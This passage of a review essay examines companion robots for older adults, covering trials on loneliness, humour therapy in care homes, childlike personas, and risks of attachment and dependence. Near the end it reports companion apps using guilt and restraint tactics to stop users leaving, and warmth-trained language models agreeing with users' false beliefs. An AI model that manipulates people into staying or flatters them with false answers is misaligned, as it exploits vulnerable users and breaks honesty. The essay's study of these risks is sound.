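| Loneliness (20 to 80) | 41.2 → 37.4 | 39.3 → 38.9 | −3.1 (95% interval −5.9 to −0.4) |
| Psychological well-being (0 to 25) | 14.5 → 16.6 | 14.6 → 14.9 | 1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Frequency of laughter (1 to 8) | 5.3 → 5.8 | 5.2 → 5.2 | 0.5 (−0.2 to 1.1) |

The reduction in loneliness, about 0.3 standard deviations, was less than half of the seven points the researchers had considered meaningful when they planned the trial. The robot group started slightly lonelier, so some of its improvement may have been a drift back towards the average. Participants knew which group they were in, and staff from the company that provided the service handed out the questionnaires when they installed and collected the robot. A small real benefit still seems the most likely explanation, because the control group hardly changed.

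The question about laughter is the closest any of these home studies came to measuring humour. People with the robot reported laughing a little more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Murayama and Takase included the question as an exploratory measure and did not analyse what the robot had said, so nobody knows how much of it was funny.

This trial is also hard to apply to ElliQ because people wrote most of BOCCO emo's conversation. At any hour, trained operators read each message, composed a sympathetic reply and had the robot speak it. Murayama and Takase expect their findings to extend to automatic robots, since people report similar experiences with them. But they also note that participants found the conversation authentic because a human was behind it. Because the lonely people in this trial received personal replies from other people, it is weak evidence for what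 software can do.

Results for other robots vary. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, in which loneliness, isolation and depression improved more among the 30 with an AI care robot than among the 30 without one. In a study of Hyodol users, loneliness fell in some groups, but not significantly.

Satisfaction can also be high when measured well-being does not change. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90, with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, who lived with the small humanoid robot RoBoHoN. They enjoyed talking to it, and four of the five wanted to keep using it after the 18 months, but standard psychological scales showed no consistent improvement. Five people are too few to show that the robot had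 no effect. However, a company that asked these women only about their satisfaction could have advertised the robot as a success.

### Meta-analyses

Pooling trials should give a firmer answer, but few trials have tested talking robots in homes. Murayama and Takase cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Yen and colleagues, which found that social robots reduce loneliness in long-term care. They also describe three randomised trials in care facilities. The trials of the robot dog Aibo and the robot seal Paro found reductions in loneliness, while the trial of Pepper, the only one of the three robots that holds conversations, found no significant change. One trial per robot is too few to show that talking is a disadvantage, but much of the evidence that social robots reduce loneliness comes from robots that cannot tell jokes.

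Other reviews also found little evidence. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a 2026 systematic review, found one case study of a humanoid and three studies of robot pets. In one of the pet studies, loneliness scores differed significantly between a control group and owners of a robot parrot that hatched from an egg and grew up. In a broader meta-analysis of care robots, Kim and Jeon (2026) concluded that the potential benefits are narrow and of low certainty. They recommend using robots in addition to human care, with a person to help, but someone living alone usually doesn't use one that way.

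### A companion compared with a coach

An eight-week MIT Media Lab study comes closer to testing a persona. *A Robotic Companion for Psychological Well-Being* (Jeong, Aymerich-Franch and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of a robot among 70 people. One had only the skills of an assistant, another also taught positive psychology exercises as a coach, and the third delivered the same exercises as a supportive companion. People formed the strongest working relationship with the companion, which also improved their well-being and readiness to change the most.

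The coach and the companion taught the same exercises, so the difference in their results comes from the robot's manner. Surveys of ElliQ cannot isolate that effect. However, the companion was supportive and behaved like a peer, and the comparison did not test the effect of jokes separately. The researchers measured well-being, not loneliness, and only about 23 people used each version.

AARP is probably mistaken in describing the participants as 70 older Americans. Jeong (2022), in *Designing and Deploying Robotic Companions to Improve Human Psychological Wellbeing*, describes what appears to be the same study, in 80 homes across the United States during the pandemic. She examined how age affected people's results, which suggests that participants' ages varied widely. The study is good evidence that a companionable manner can help adults over a two-month period, but much weaker evidence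 about people in their eighties.

### How a trial could isolate humour

Every ElliQ owner gets a robot that jokes, greets them, remembers their pets, plays music and calls their family. If owners become less lonely, any of these features could be the reason.

Even if people in the data who hear more jokes also like the robot more, that would not show that the jokes had an effect. Cheerful people may ask for more jokes, and the robot's software learns from how each person has reacted before, so someone who already likes the robot will probably hear more of its humour.

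A trial of humour could give all participants the same robot and randomly assign whether it jokes. *The impact of encouraging utterances* provides a partial model, since it examined a single kind of remark, encouragement, over six weeks of conversations with older adults.

Researchers would recruit people over 65 who live alone and want a companion robot, including some who do not care for jokes. Everyone would receive the same robot, with the same voice, reminders, games and memory. In half the homes, it would make gentle jokes at set moments, such as after a greeting or a completed exercise. In the others, it would make a friendly remark of the same length at those moments. Without these remarks, the joking robot would also talk more than the other, which is the weakness of the experiment with the nurse robot EveR-4.

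Researchers would first have to check that other older people find the jokes funny, which the Mikan experiment did not do. They would also need enough material to last for months. If a language model supplied part of the conversation, they would have to check samples from both groups, because the model might add jokes to the serious version or leave them out of the funny one.

The trial should last at least six months, with measurements before the robot arrives and after one, three and six months. If humour works mainly through novelty, an advantage seen at one month would disappear by six months. Interviewers who do not know which version a person has should ask separately about liking, rapport, acceptance and loneliness. The robot should log whether it or the person started each conversation, and how often someone tells it to be quiet. Anyone who returns the robot should stay in the trial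 and answer the remaining questionnaires.

The number of people a trial needs depends on the outcome it measures. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference *D*, each group needs roughly 16 × (*s*/*D*)² people, where *s* is the standard deviation. In the Japanese trial, having a robot reduced loneliness by 3.1 points, and the changes in people's scores had a standard deviation of about 5.6. If humour accounted for one of those points, detecting its effect would require about 500 people in each group. Detecting an effect on liking of 0.4 standard deviations, at the cautious end of the estimates for EveR-4, would require only about 100 in each.

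A university could hardly afford 1,000 robots, and Broadbent made the same point to Demaitre about smaller numbers. Intuition Robotics has already shipped a few thousand robots and updates their software every three or four weeks, so it could run the larger trial with new customers mostly by changing what the robot says.

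## Observation in care homes and with people who have dementia

In a care home, other residents and staff are in the room with the robot, whereas a person who lives alone with one usually hears its jokes alone. Researchers can therefore watch who makes a joke, who laughs and who stays out of it. They can also usefully compare a joking robot with the joking between residents and staff when no robot is present, and with visits from human performers, which a large trial has tested.

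### Joking between residents and staff

Lung and Liu (2016), in *How the perspectives of nursing assistants and frail elderly residents*, interviewed 18 nursing assistants and 15 residents from six nursing homes in Hong Kong. The residents were 84 years old on average, and none had serious cognitive impairment. Both groups mostly described polite, practical contact, such as help with washing and morning greetings. Joking was one sign that an assistant and a resident had become closer.

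Some of the jokes were ruder than a robot company would script. One assistant said she would yell at a certain old lady, who would probably yell back because she knew it was a joke. A resident said assistants teased her that she was pudgy but had nice skin. When they told her they wanted her to be their mother, she said she would call them "daughter". She added that other residents would not put up with being called fat, so assistants had to know people before teasing them.

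The Hong Kong interviews may explain why a student reacted badly when the joking NAO robot called them a "potato". The resident accepted teasing from people who washed and dressed residents every day, and she could tease them back. Help also went both ways, as when one resident offered an assistant ointment for a headache and later asked whether it had worked. A robot could store a list of people who enjoy teasing, but it doesn't feel pain, so residents couldn't return its help in this way.

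Not everyone wanted this closeness. One resident said there was little joking because residents and workers led different lives. Lung and Liu also relied on what people told them, and an assistant may be more likely to remember jokes that people enjoyed than jokes that hurt someone.

### The SMILE trial of humour therapy

In *The Sydney Multisite Intervention of LaughterBosses and ElderClowns (SMILE) study*, Low, Brodaty and colleagues (2013) tested whether humour improves residents' health. They randomly assigned 35 Sydney nursing homes to humour therapy or usual care. The 398 residents had an average age of 84.5, and 78 per cent had been diagnosed with dementia.

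In the 17 homes with humour therapy, a professional performer called an ElderClown made 9 to 12 weekly visits. One staff member, the LaughterBoss, had a day's training, helped during the visits and tried to keep the humour going at other times. The performers learned about each resident beforehand and adapted to them. They might ask a woman with moderate dementia which silly hat suited them best. A man with severe dementia might play pretend tennis with a ball on a wire while the performer gave an exaggerated commentary. Unlike most of the robot jokes in the experiments above, these games don't depend on understanding a punch line.

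The main outcome was depression. Agitation, which covers behaviour such as pacing and shouting, was one of several secondary outcomes. Lower scores are better on both scales:

| Outcome | Group | Start | Week 13 | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Humour therapy | 8.5 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Depression | Usual care | 7.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Agitation | Humour therapy | 45.3 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| Agitation | Usual care | 38.9 | 37.9 | 39.0 |

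Depression fell by about the same amount in both groups, so the therapy showed no benefit on the study's main measure. Only 29 per cent of residents showed signs of probable or possible depression, which left little room for improvement. Social engagement and quality of life did not differ significantly between the groups either.

Agitation did improve, with an adjusted difference between the groups of about 2.5 points at week 26. The researchers equate this to two agitated behaviours falling from daily to once a week. They point out that risperidone, an antipsychotic drug, reduced agitation by about 3 points in three pooled trials and has side effects that humour does not. This comparison is encouraging but loose, because no single trial compared the two treatments in similar residents.

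The agitation result is also weaker than it looks. The overall p value was 0.011, which would not be significant after a strict correction for the six outcomes the researchers tested. The humour group started out more agitated and so had more room to improve, although the analysis adjusted for this. The staff who rated agitation knew whether a clown had been visiting.

The team therefore also had observers record residents' behaviour directly on a touchpad. Low, Goodenough and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of humor therapy on nursing home residents*, report that residents in the humour group spent less time highly agitated and more time happy than the control group. The effect on happiness was 0.40 at week 13 and 0.24 at week 26, and the effect on agitation was under 0.2 both times. The paper studies the same residents, so it checks the first result but is not an independent replication.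 Observers saw less agitation by week 13, whereas staff ratings showed no difference until week 26, well after the weekly visits had ended. A small real benefit still seems likely, probably clearer for happiness than for agitation.

The control homes had no extra visitor, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from humour and how much from the weekly attention of someone who had learned about each resident. Low and colleagues believe that engagement and play produced the benefit. *'Our role is to listen more than entertain'* (DiGiacomo, Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a study of Australian humour specialists, makes a similar point in its title. ElliQ's owners also ranked questions about their well-being above its funny remarks.

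Staff made a difference too. *Successful ingredients in the SMILE study* (2014) examined the 17 homes that received the therapy. LaughterBosses were more committed where managers supported the programme, and residents engaged more where the LaughterBoss was committed. More engaged residents had lower depression and agitation scores, though this may be partly because residents who feel better find it easier to join in. Still, a joking robot will probably help less in a home where nobody is given time to use it with residents.

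### Laughing at mistakes with Ommie

Ommie is a tabletop robot in a knitted sweater, and its body swells and shrinks so that people can feel it "breathe" and follow along. In *Exploring robot-led activities between people living with dementia and family care partners*, Limprayoon, Ghose and colleagues (2026) had Ommie lead 17 pairs of people through breathing exercises and songs such as "Sweet Caroline". Each pair included at least one person with signs of dementia, and most pairs were couples.

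The robot's designers meant it to be a guide, and it told no jokes. The humour came from the people, mostly when something went wrong. A woman with dementia laughed at her carer for singing at the wrong moment, then covered her mouth when she came in too early herself. Another pair laughed at each other for singing off-key. When a man with dementia said he wished he could sing better, his carer laughed along with him. Five of the 17 pairs laughed at mistakes.

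Participants also played small pranks. One woman with dementia, who had been told not to touch the robot again, pretended she was about to. A carer said she and her partner felt more connected because the session was fun and "we can be goofy about it".

In these scenes the humour comes from the people, while the robot just keeps singing. Two people get the song wrong together, and neither has to correct the other. This may matter to couples in which one partner has become the other's helper. A robot that joked about the mistakes could easily spoil the effect, because a wife's laughter at her husband's singing depends on their decades of marriage.

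The evidence is thin, though. Only one researcher coded the behaviour in 11 of the 17 videos. No pairs did the same activities without a robot, and they might have laughed as much if they had. Limprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty of the robot or the activities themselves could explain what they saw.

Several participants wanted more playful features, such as jokes and riddles, although the paper does not give a number. The researchers are open to the idea but warn that too playful a robot could treat its users like children or distract them from the instructions. This caution is sensible but untested, because no participant used a more playful Ommie. The nearest evidence comes from an earlier design session, in which a carer felt that the robot nodded too often. The carer worried that it seemed too social and would draw the attention of the person with dementia away from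 their partner. The team made it nod less, but telling jokes would draw far more attention than nodding.

### Pepper in group sessions

Pepper is a humanoid robot, 1.2 metres tall, with the face of a big-eyed child. In *Exploring Human-Robot Interaction with the Elderly*, Carros, Meurer and colleagues (2020) took it to a German care home twice a week for ten weeks, where it led music quizzes, exercises and games. Six residents aged 80 to 94 took part, none diagnosed with dementia. A 91-year-old man soon dropped out because he could not understand Pepper's voice even with his hearing aid, which left five women.

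When Pepper said something that did not suit the moment, the residents found it funny and tended to turn from the robot to one another and laugh together. This supports the suggestion in *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* that listeners may take a robot's out-of-place reply as a joke, at least when they are with other people.

Other failures were not funny, because residents had asked a kind question and wanted a reply. They would tell Pepper it was nice that it had come back, and ask whether it was happy too. Pepper answered that it had not understood, and gave exactly the same answer when they repeated the question. The residents often gave up at that point. Still, they were mostly patient with the robot, and one said, "Well, the little guy has still to learn."

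Some of Pepper's apparent wit and good timing came from a researcher at the back of the room, who typed in residents' answers when the speech recognition failed and could make Pepper call on someone by name with a line such as "come play with me, Mrs. E." The residents knew that a person partly controlled the robot, but not when. A second researcher sat with them and ran the session.

In *Promoting activity in long-term care facilities with the social robot Pepper* (2022), a Norwegian team tried Pepper in long-term care. Residents and staff said they enjoyed it but also had concerns. In *Digital technology, emotions, and social relationships in dementia care*, Persson, Bivall and Thunman (2026) describe 20 sessions with Pepper, each with four to six residents and up to three care workers. Here too, most of the humour came from people joking about the robot. These jokes brought the group together.

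### How much of the humour staff carry

The Norwegian staff had expected Pepper to "free up hands, which it did not". Somebody had to start and control it, and one care worker said this took more time than leading an activity without it. Residents became frustrated when they could not keep up with its exercises. Robots that do not talk also need help. Felding (2024) found in *The Woman with the Dog* that pet robots in Danish nursing homes became part of the home only with care and tinkering from people.

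In Germany the care workers did get some time back. After the third session they mostly stayed away and looked after other residents, which was possible only because two researchers had taken over. One resident seemed to enjoy the researchers at least as much as the robot, and said it was nice that young people were doing this for the old.

Staff also have to judge what a resident believes about the robot. Iversen studied how patients and care-givers reach a shared understanding of what is going on when they use robot animals. A care worker's joke about a robot dog's batteries could embarrass a resident who treats it as a dog, but might be welcome to one who is knowingly playing along. A robot with a stock of jokes about being a machine probably can't tell which residents are playing along, though a care worker who knows them often can.

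People in a group can laugh together without a robot. Persson and colleagues' review of 15 studies includes a Swedish one in which people in dementia care played Wii sports games while others watched, and the players and spectators cheered, teased and laughed. The Pepper robot's body did give people something extra to joke about. But no study in the review compared a joking robot with a serious one, so observers cannot tell how much of the residents' laughter the robot's persona caused.

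Observers also mainly see the residents who chose to come. The former manager of the German home described another group who did not take the robot seriously and wanted nothing to do with it. Those who come may smile out of politeness, and people with advanced dementia often can't explain afterwards what they enjoyed. Software is no easy substitute for human observation, since in the German experiment with the robot Navel it wrongly classified older people's concentration as sadness or disgust.

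### Talking robots for people with cognitive decline

A robot in someone's home has to keep the conversation going without a care worker's help. In *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline*, Figueroa, Yamazaki and colleagues (2023) put the small humanoid RoBoHoN in the homes of people in Japan who lived alone. RoBoHoN talks like a small boy, says good morning at seven and good night at ten, and sometimes sings, exercises or plays by itself to attract attention.

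The team first tested it for six months with an 88-year-old woman who had Alzheimer's disease and lived in supported housing. She spoke only in short sentences and could keep up a conversation for one or two turns. A joke with a set-up, a question and a punch line would take at least that many turns. She could enjoy a silly song without having to respond or remember how it began.

Further participants then had the robot for 7 to 20 weeks and kept using it. This is a good result for a machine that had to work unattended. It is evidence that people accepted the robot, but not that they found it funny. Every participant's robot had the same boyish character, so the trial can't show whether that character helped.

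Figueroa and colleagues also mention an earlier robot, MARIO, whose users with dementia had trouble when it combined spoken and visual cues. A carer who tried Ommie likewise said that her partner found it hard to concentrate on two things at once. ElliQ's animators time head turns and changes of light to go with its spoken lines, which may make jokes harder for some people with dementia to follow.

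### Robots that imitate a child

Hyodol, the South Korean doll, takes the childlike persona furthest. Kim Ji-hee, who heads the company, noticed that many of the older people she interviewed spoke fondly of parents and mentors. According to Malay Mail, she therefore wrote the doll as a grandchild who would "love its users unconditionally". In one of her first scripts, the doll says to an owner who has just come home, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day," and then asks to come along next time.

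These lines are affectionate and contain no jokes, but owners do laugh. Bang Chun-ja, who is 78 and lives alone, said in The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) that her doll "only makes me laugh" and that she never gets hurt with it. She prefers it to people, according to Arab News' *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). She may be laughing because the doll is sweet, or because a toy scolding her for going out is absurd. Unlike the women in the German care home, she usually has nobody to laugh with.

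The robot's greeting makes coming home more pleasant, but it might also make an isolated person feel guilty about leaving. Someone with dementia could take it literally and worry that a child has been left alone in the flat. A line such as "Tell me who you saw today" would be just as warm and would give the owner a reason to go out.

Families had bought only about 1,000 of the 12,000 or more Hyodol dolls in South Korea by November 2025, Todaii News reports. Public welfare programmes supplied most of the rest. The figures therefore show that agencies want the doll, but are weaker evidence of how many older people would choose a grandchild persona. Agencies also have reasons besides the persona to like the doll, which gives reminders and alerts relatives when its sensors detect an emergency, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025). South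 Korea recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024, in which a person died alone and lay undiscovered for some time.

Kim argues that the doll's babyish look wins older people's trust and makes it less daunting for those unused to technology. This is plausible, and some owners do take to the character. A Korea Herald report carried by Dawn found that users of Hyodol and similar robots called them "human" or "family", and that none described them as machines or dolls. *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care* (Jung and Kim, 2026) also describes strong emotional reactions to Hyodol's grandchild character. *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home* (Yoon, Lee and Sohn, 2026) lists warmth and attachment among the ways in which owners who live alone relate to the doll as a person. These three sources describe owners' feelings towards the doll but do not compare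 the grandchild with an adult character.

In the United States, Robin the Robot behaves like a little girl and visits nursing homes and children's hospital wards. It is a physical robot, unlike the voice program of the same name. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that about 30 health care facilities were using it and that remote operators controlled most of what it did. When a resident laughs at something Robin says, an operator may therefore be responsible, as was sometimes the case with Pepper in Germany.

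### Whether older people find robots childish

Some older people dislike the idea of social robots. In *Informing existing technology acceptance models*, Felber, Lipworth and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 older people and 40 professional or family carers in Switzerland and showed them pictures and videos of Pepper and the robotic seal Paro. One older person living at home shook their head at Pepper and said, "You get so childish when you're that old," adding that they would rather find something to read. A nursing home worker thought that residents might enjoy Paro but use it only in their rooms, out of embarrassment.

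Others were more welcoming. One older person would rather have a nice Pepper than an unpleasant human carer who was only there for the money. The interviewees were reacting to videos. In Germany, several residents who were frightened of Pepper at first grew fond of it over the weeks, so a video may put people off more than the robot itself would. But the German residents had agreed to ten weeks of sessions, which the person who preferred reading would probably have declined.

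People who complain that a robot is "childish" may mean that it behaves like a child or that it treats the user like one. Hyodol behaves like a child, but it also makes its owner the grandmother, the senior figure in the relationship. The German resident took a similar role when she said that "the little guy" still had to learn. An adult persona does not guarantee respect. Ommie has no childish character, yet it ended every activity with "Great job!", which some adults might find more patronising than a doll that asks for a hug. Its designers added the praise after their early sessions with people with dementia and their carers.

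Some of the Swiss interviewees thought robots were more suitable for people with dementia. That view deserves some suspicion, because people can easily recommend a toy for somebody else, and a person with dementia may be less able to object. The people with dementia who met Ommie, aged 64 to 93, had clear preferences. One wanted more songs that she knew, another preferred drumming to singing, and a third did not like to sing.

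None of these studies gave the same people a childlike and an adult version of one robot, which would be a direct way to find out which they prefer. In the meantime, designers could, at no cost, copy the nursing assistants in one of the Hong Kong homes who called a retired teacher "teacher". He loved it because it showed that they knew what he had done all his life.

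## Emotional attachment, dependence and misplaced trust

A warm robot could harm an older person in three ways. The owner may grieve if the robot breaks or its maker goes out of business. They may spend time with it that they would otherwise have spent with other people. They may also believe it when it is wrong because its manner is caring. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, someone can love a robot and still see her friends every week, and a person may follow a robot's bad advice about medication without feeling any attachment to it.

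### Pepper in two retirement villages

In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) tested whether a robot that displays emotion misleads older people about what it is, and whether they become attached to it over time. They recruited 17 residents of two retirement villages. Two scored too low on a cognitive test and one dropped out, leaving nine men and five women aged 61 to 90.

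Each person met the humanoid robot Pepper eight times over four weeks, for five to eight minutes each time. Pepper talked about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds and asked simple questions, such as whether the person had ever been to Greece. If they described a happy trip, it replied, "That sounds nice," and went on with its talk. An experimenter told the robot when to continue.

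In the emotional version, Pepper spoke faster and at a higher pitch to seem happy, raised its chin and made larger arm movements. It did the opposite to seem sad. Ten people had four sessions with this version and four with a neutral one, in varying order. The other four people met only the neutral version.

The researchers measured attachment with nine statements adapted from a questionnaire about products, such as "I have a bond with Pepper". Five people scored low, seven medium and two high. The robot's emotional behaviour made no significant difference to overall attachment. Nor did attachment grow over the four weeks, as the team had expected. The two highly attached people averaged about 4.1 out of 5. Their scores were already high after four sessions and stayed high.

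These results are reassuring but weak. Comparing a group of ten with a group of four would usually detect a difference only if it were very large, about 1.8 standard deviations or more. Comparing the two versions within the group of ten is more sensitive, but could still easily miss a moderate effect. Thirteen participants were also married or in a relationship and said they were not lonely, whereas agencies mostly give companion robots to isolated people. Eight short talks about ancient monuments also provide little evidence of how a widow would feel after three years of daily conversation with a robot.

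The team looked for deception indirectly by asking whether people saw the robot as a social being. The ten people who met both versions gave higher ratings than the four who met only the neutral one (p = 0.046). If the emotional displays had caused this difference, the ten should have rated the emotional version significantly higher than the neutral one, but they didn't. The researchers also compared the groups on 13 scales, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.

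Afterwards, the researchers explained emotional deception and asked the 14 participants whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three thought it had, and all three found this acceptable because otherwise it would have seemed too much like a machine. Two of the three were the highly attached participants. Most of the others had thought of Pepper as a machine or tool all along.

Van Maris and colleagues report in their results that four people said they would miss Pepper, but their discussion gives 36 per cent, which would be five. Half of those who would miss the robot had scored low on attachment. The researchers suggest that these people would miss the novelty and the social occasion more than the robot. If so, asking people whether they would miss a robot may overstate their attachment to it.

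Participants who were more attached to Pepper also trusted it more. Average trust was 2.75 out of 5 in the low-attachment group, 3.25 in the medium group and 3.75 in the high group. The researchers worry that attached users might rely on a robot too much. But the high group contained only two people, and the published statistics fit 24 sets of ratings, so the analysis seems to have counted ten participants twice. The participants' trust was not necessarily misplaced, since Pepper was reciting prepared facts.

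In *A New Perspective on Robot Ethics through Investigating Human–Robot Interactions*, Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021) tried to go beyond questionnaires with the same 14 people by filming every session to look for signs of discomfort. People mostly reacted to what Pepper was talking about, so the recordings could not show how the robot's emotional manner affected them. They laughed, for example, when their guess at the length of the Great Wall of China was wrong. Van Maris and colleagues conclude that researchers lack adequate tools for measuring the ethical impact of long-term contact with robots, and ask whether researchers should develop such tools before developing more robots.

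### When a robot changes or its maker closes

At the end of the experiment, each participant received a photograph of themselves with Pepper and the experimenter's contact details, in case they wanted to see the robot again. Owners of commercial robots may not be treated as considerately when their time with the robot ends. Jan Worrell's ElliQ worked again after a storm cut off her electricity, but a robot that depends on its maker's servers could stop working permanently if the company failed.

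Most of the evidence about such losses concerns chatbots. For *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) collected posts from five Reddit forums, used a language model to find those about the end of a relationship with an AI companion, and analysed about 800 of them by hand. Some relationships ended because the app shut down. Users of one such app, Soulmate, held digital funerals for their companions. Others ended after an update. When Replika removed erotic role play in 2023, users called their companions "cold" and "lobotomized", although the app still worked.

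People who gave a companion a human name and spoke of it as a partner or relative tended to describe more intense grief. Those who believed the change was reversible often kept trying to repair the companion. One person repeatedly loaded old conversations and letters into a new system, watched it fail again and wrote of being unable to stop. People who saw the loss as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on.

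Forum posts cannot show how common this grief is, because people untroubled by an update have little reason to write about it. They also do not show that a humanlike persona causes grief, since people already attached may be more inclined to use human language. The study also provides little evidence about older people. But its distinction between a clear ending and an uncertain one probably matters for robots too. A person with dementia who keeps asking where the robot has gone may hear the bad news as if for the first time with each answer.

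An update can take away a robot's familiar character even though the owner still has the same robot. When Intuition Robotics replaced ElliQ's flat voice, it did not report whether anyone missed the old one. Changing the language model could also alter the robot's humour. A company could reduce the shock by telling owners what will change and letting them keep the old voice for a while.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose that designers plan a companion's ending from the start and use it to encourage contact with people. They found no major chatbot platform that did this, and their own designs are untested illustrations. Kamino, Šabanović and Jung interviewed robot owners and representatives of companies that develop and repair robots. Owners worried about their robots becoming obsolete, and companies supported them by repairing robots, reusing them and helping owners let go of those they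 could no longer use.

### When the owner dies

A robot may also outlive its owner. Clara Xi, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is asking older Canadians what should then happen to the robot and the personal data it holds, according to the newspaper article *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026). Her study, which she is running at the University of Manitoba, was still under way in October 2026, so it had no findings yet on what older people want.

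In *Rules for Robots*, Xi and Oehlberg (2026) worked with six older adults over several sessions to design privacy rules for a robot. One participant, John, wrote a story about a robot called Robbie and its owner, Pat. While chatting to an old friend of Pat's, Robbie praises Pat's knowledge of trees, then adds that Pat has begun to forget some of them. A sociable persona could make such leaks more likely, because the robot has to find something to talk about.

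Stricter rules can also cause harm. In a story by another participant, Karen, a robot refuses to tell an emergency crew which medicines its owner takes. Karen and others suggested that someone with power of attorney should be able to control the robot if its owner no longer can. One man wanted a second person to witness important changes.

These participants were planning for illness, not death, and generally considered themselves healthy. But the problem of who takes control is harder after a death, because the owner can no longer object. A mother might complain about her son to a friendly robot, and he might then inherit the robot and its memory. She could prevent this by choosing in advance to have the memory erased, but only if someone tells her clearly that the robot keeps one.

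### Heavy use and human contact

People can become dependent on a companion even if it never breaks down. The largest controlled trial on this subject used ChatGPT, not a robot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to chat with it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging voice that was more emotionally expressive in tone and content. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

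At the end of the trial, participants were very slightly less lonely on average, but also socialised slightly less with people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, could have caused these changes.

The main warning is that people who spent more time with the chatbot finished the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. The measure of dependence covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, ranging from about 1 minute to nearly 28.

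The researchers randomised the type of chatbot but not the time people spent on it. Heavy use might have caused loneliness, or people who became lonelier during the month might have talked to the chatbot more. For example, someone whose closest friend moved away in the second week would probably have felt lonelier and used the chatbot more. The trial therefore identifies heavy users as a group worth watching, but it doesn't show that they would have been better off using the chatbot less.

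The comparison between voices is more relevant to personas. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Dependence was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice and 0.07 points lower with the neutral one, on a five-point scale. These tiny differences shrank or disappeared among heavier users, particularly those with the neutral voice. Nothing in these results suggests that an expressive manner in itself makes people more dependent.

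However, people spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. If extra time causes dependence, a warm manner could indirectly increase dependence by keeping people talking. An analysis that adjusts for time would hide that effect.

A companion paper by Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT reported the same trial together with data on ordinary ChatGPT use. They used software to look for emotional cues in more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence. The survey and usage data are additional evidence, but the two papers count as only one trial. Four of the researchers on Fang and colleagues' paper worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

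These results transfer only partly to older robot owners. The participants' average age was 40, and about half had full-time jobs. A retired person who lives alone may have fewer conversations for a robot to displace, but losing even one weekly phone call could matter more. ElliQ also starts many conversations itself, so heavy use may reflect the robot's settings as much as its owner's need for company. But it also suggests calls to family, which ChatGPT was not set up to do in the trial. Just over half of the users in the company's survey agreed that ElliQ helped them connect with other people. Counts of their calls and visits before and after the robot arrived would be much better evidence, but the survey did not collect them.

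### Emotional appeals at the end of a conversation

Some apps make it harder to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. They used GPT-4o to play the user, who chatted for a while and then announced that it was time to go. Human coders sorted the manipulative replies into six types:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
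- hinting at something the user will miss
- implying that leaving will hurt the companion
- pressing the user with questions
- ignoring the goodbye
- using words of physical restraint, as if holding the user back

The team examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found manipulative tactics in more than a third of the replies from the apps that used them. One app, Flourish, used none, so developers can evidently build a companion without them. In later experiments with American adults, manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement as ordinary goodbyes. Curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so time spent talking can be a poor measure of how much someone values a companion.

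The experiments did not involve robots or focus on older people, but some robot scripts come close to these tactics. Hyodol, for example, says "I waited for you all day", although it says this when its owner returns, not when she leaves. A joke could also be used to delay a goodbye. "Before you go, do you want to hear what the toaster said?" may be harmless once, but would be a nuisance if the robot said it whenever its owner tried to leave.

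App makers often earn more when people stay longer. This incentive is weaker for ElliQ, because its users pay a fixed fee or nothing and its maker limits how often the robot approaches them each day. High interaction counts still help the company impress investors and public agencies. A good farewell from a robot would be short and leave the person free to go, such as "Have a nice time with Margaret."

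### Warm language models and false beliefs

The third risk is that a friendly robot will be wrong and its owner will believe it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether warmth itself makes models less accurate. They had every chatbot reply in 1,617 real conversations with people rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five language models on these replies and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers.

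| Type of question | Increase in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but that probably reflects particular models and harder conditions, so the average is a better guide to the overall effect. The average increase is still substantial, because the original models' error rates ranged from only 4 to 35 per cent.

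The gap widened when the user seemed vulnerable. If a message expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than that of the originals. The researchers also added mistaken beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The gap was then 11 points, or 12.1 points if the user also expressed an emotion. The warm models were more likely to agree with the user, a tendency called sycophancy.

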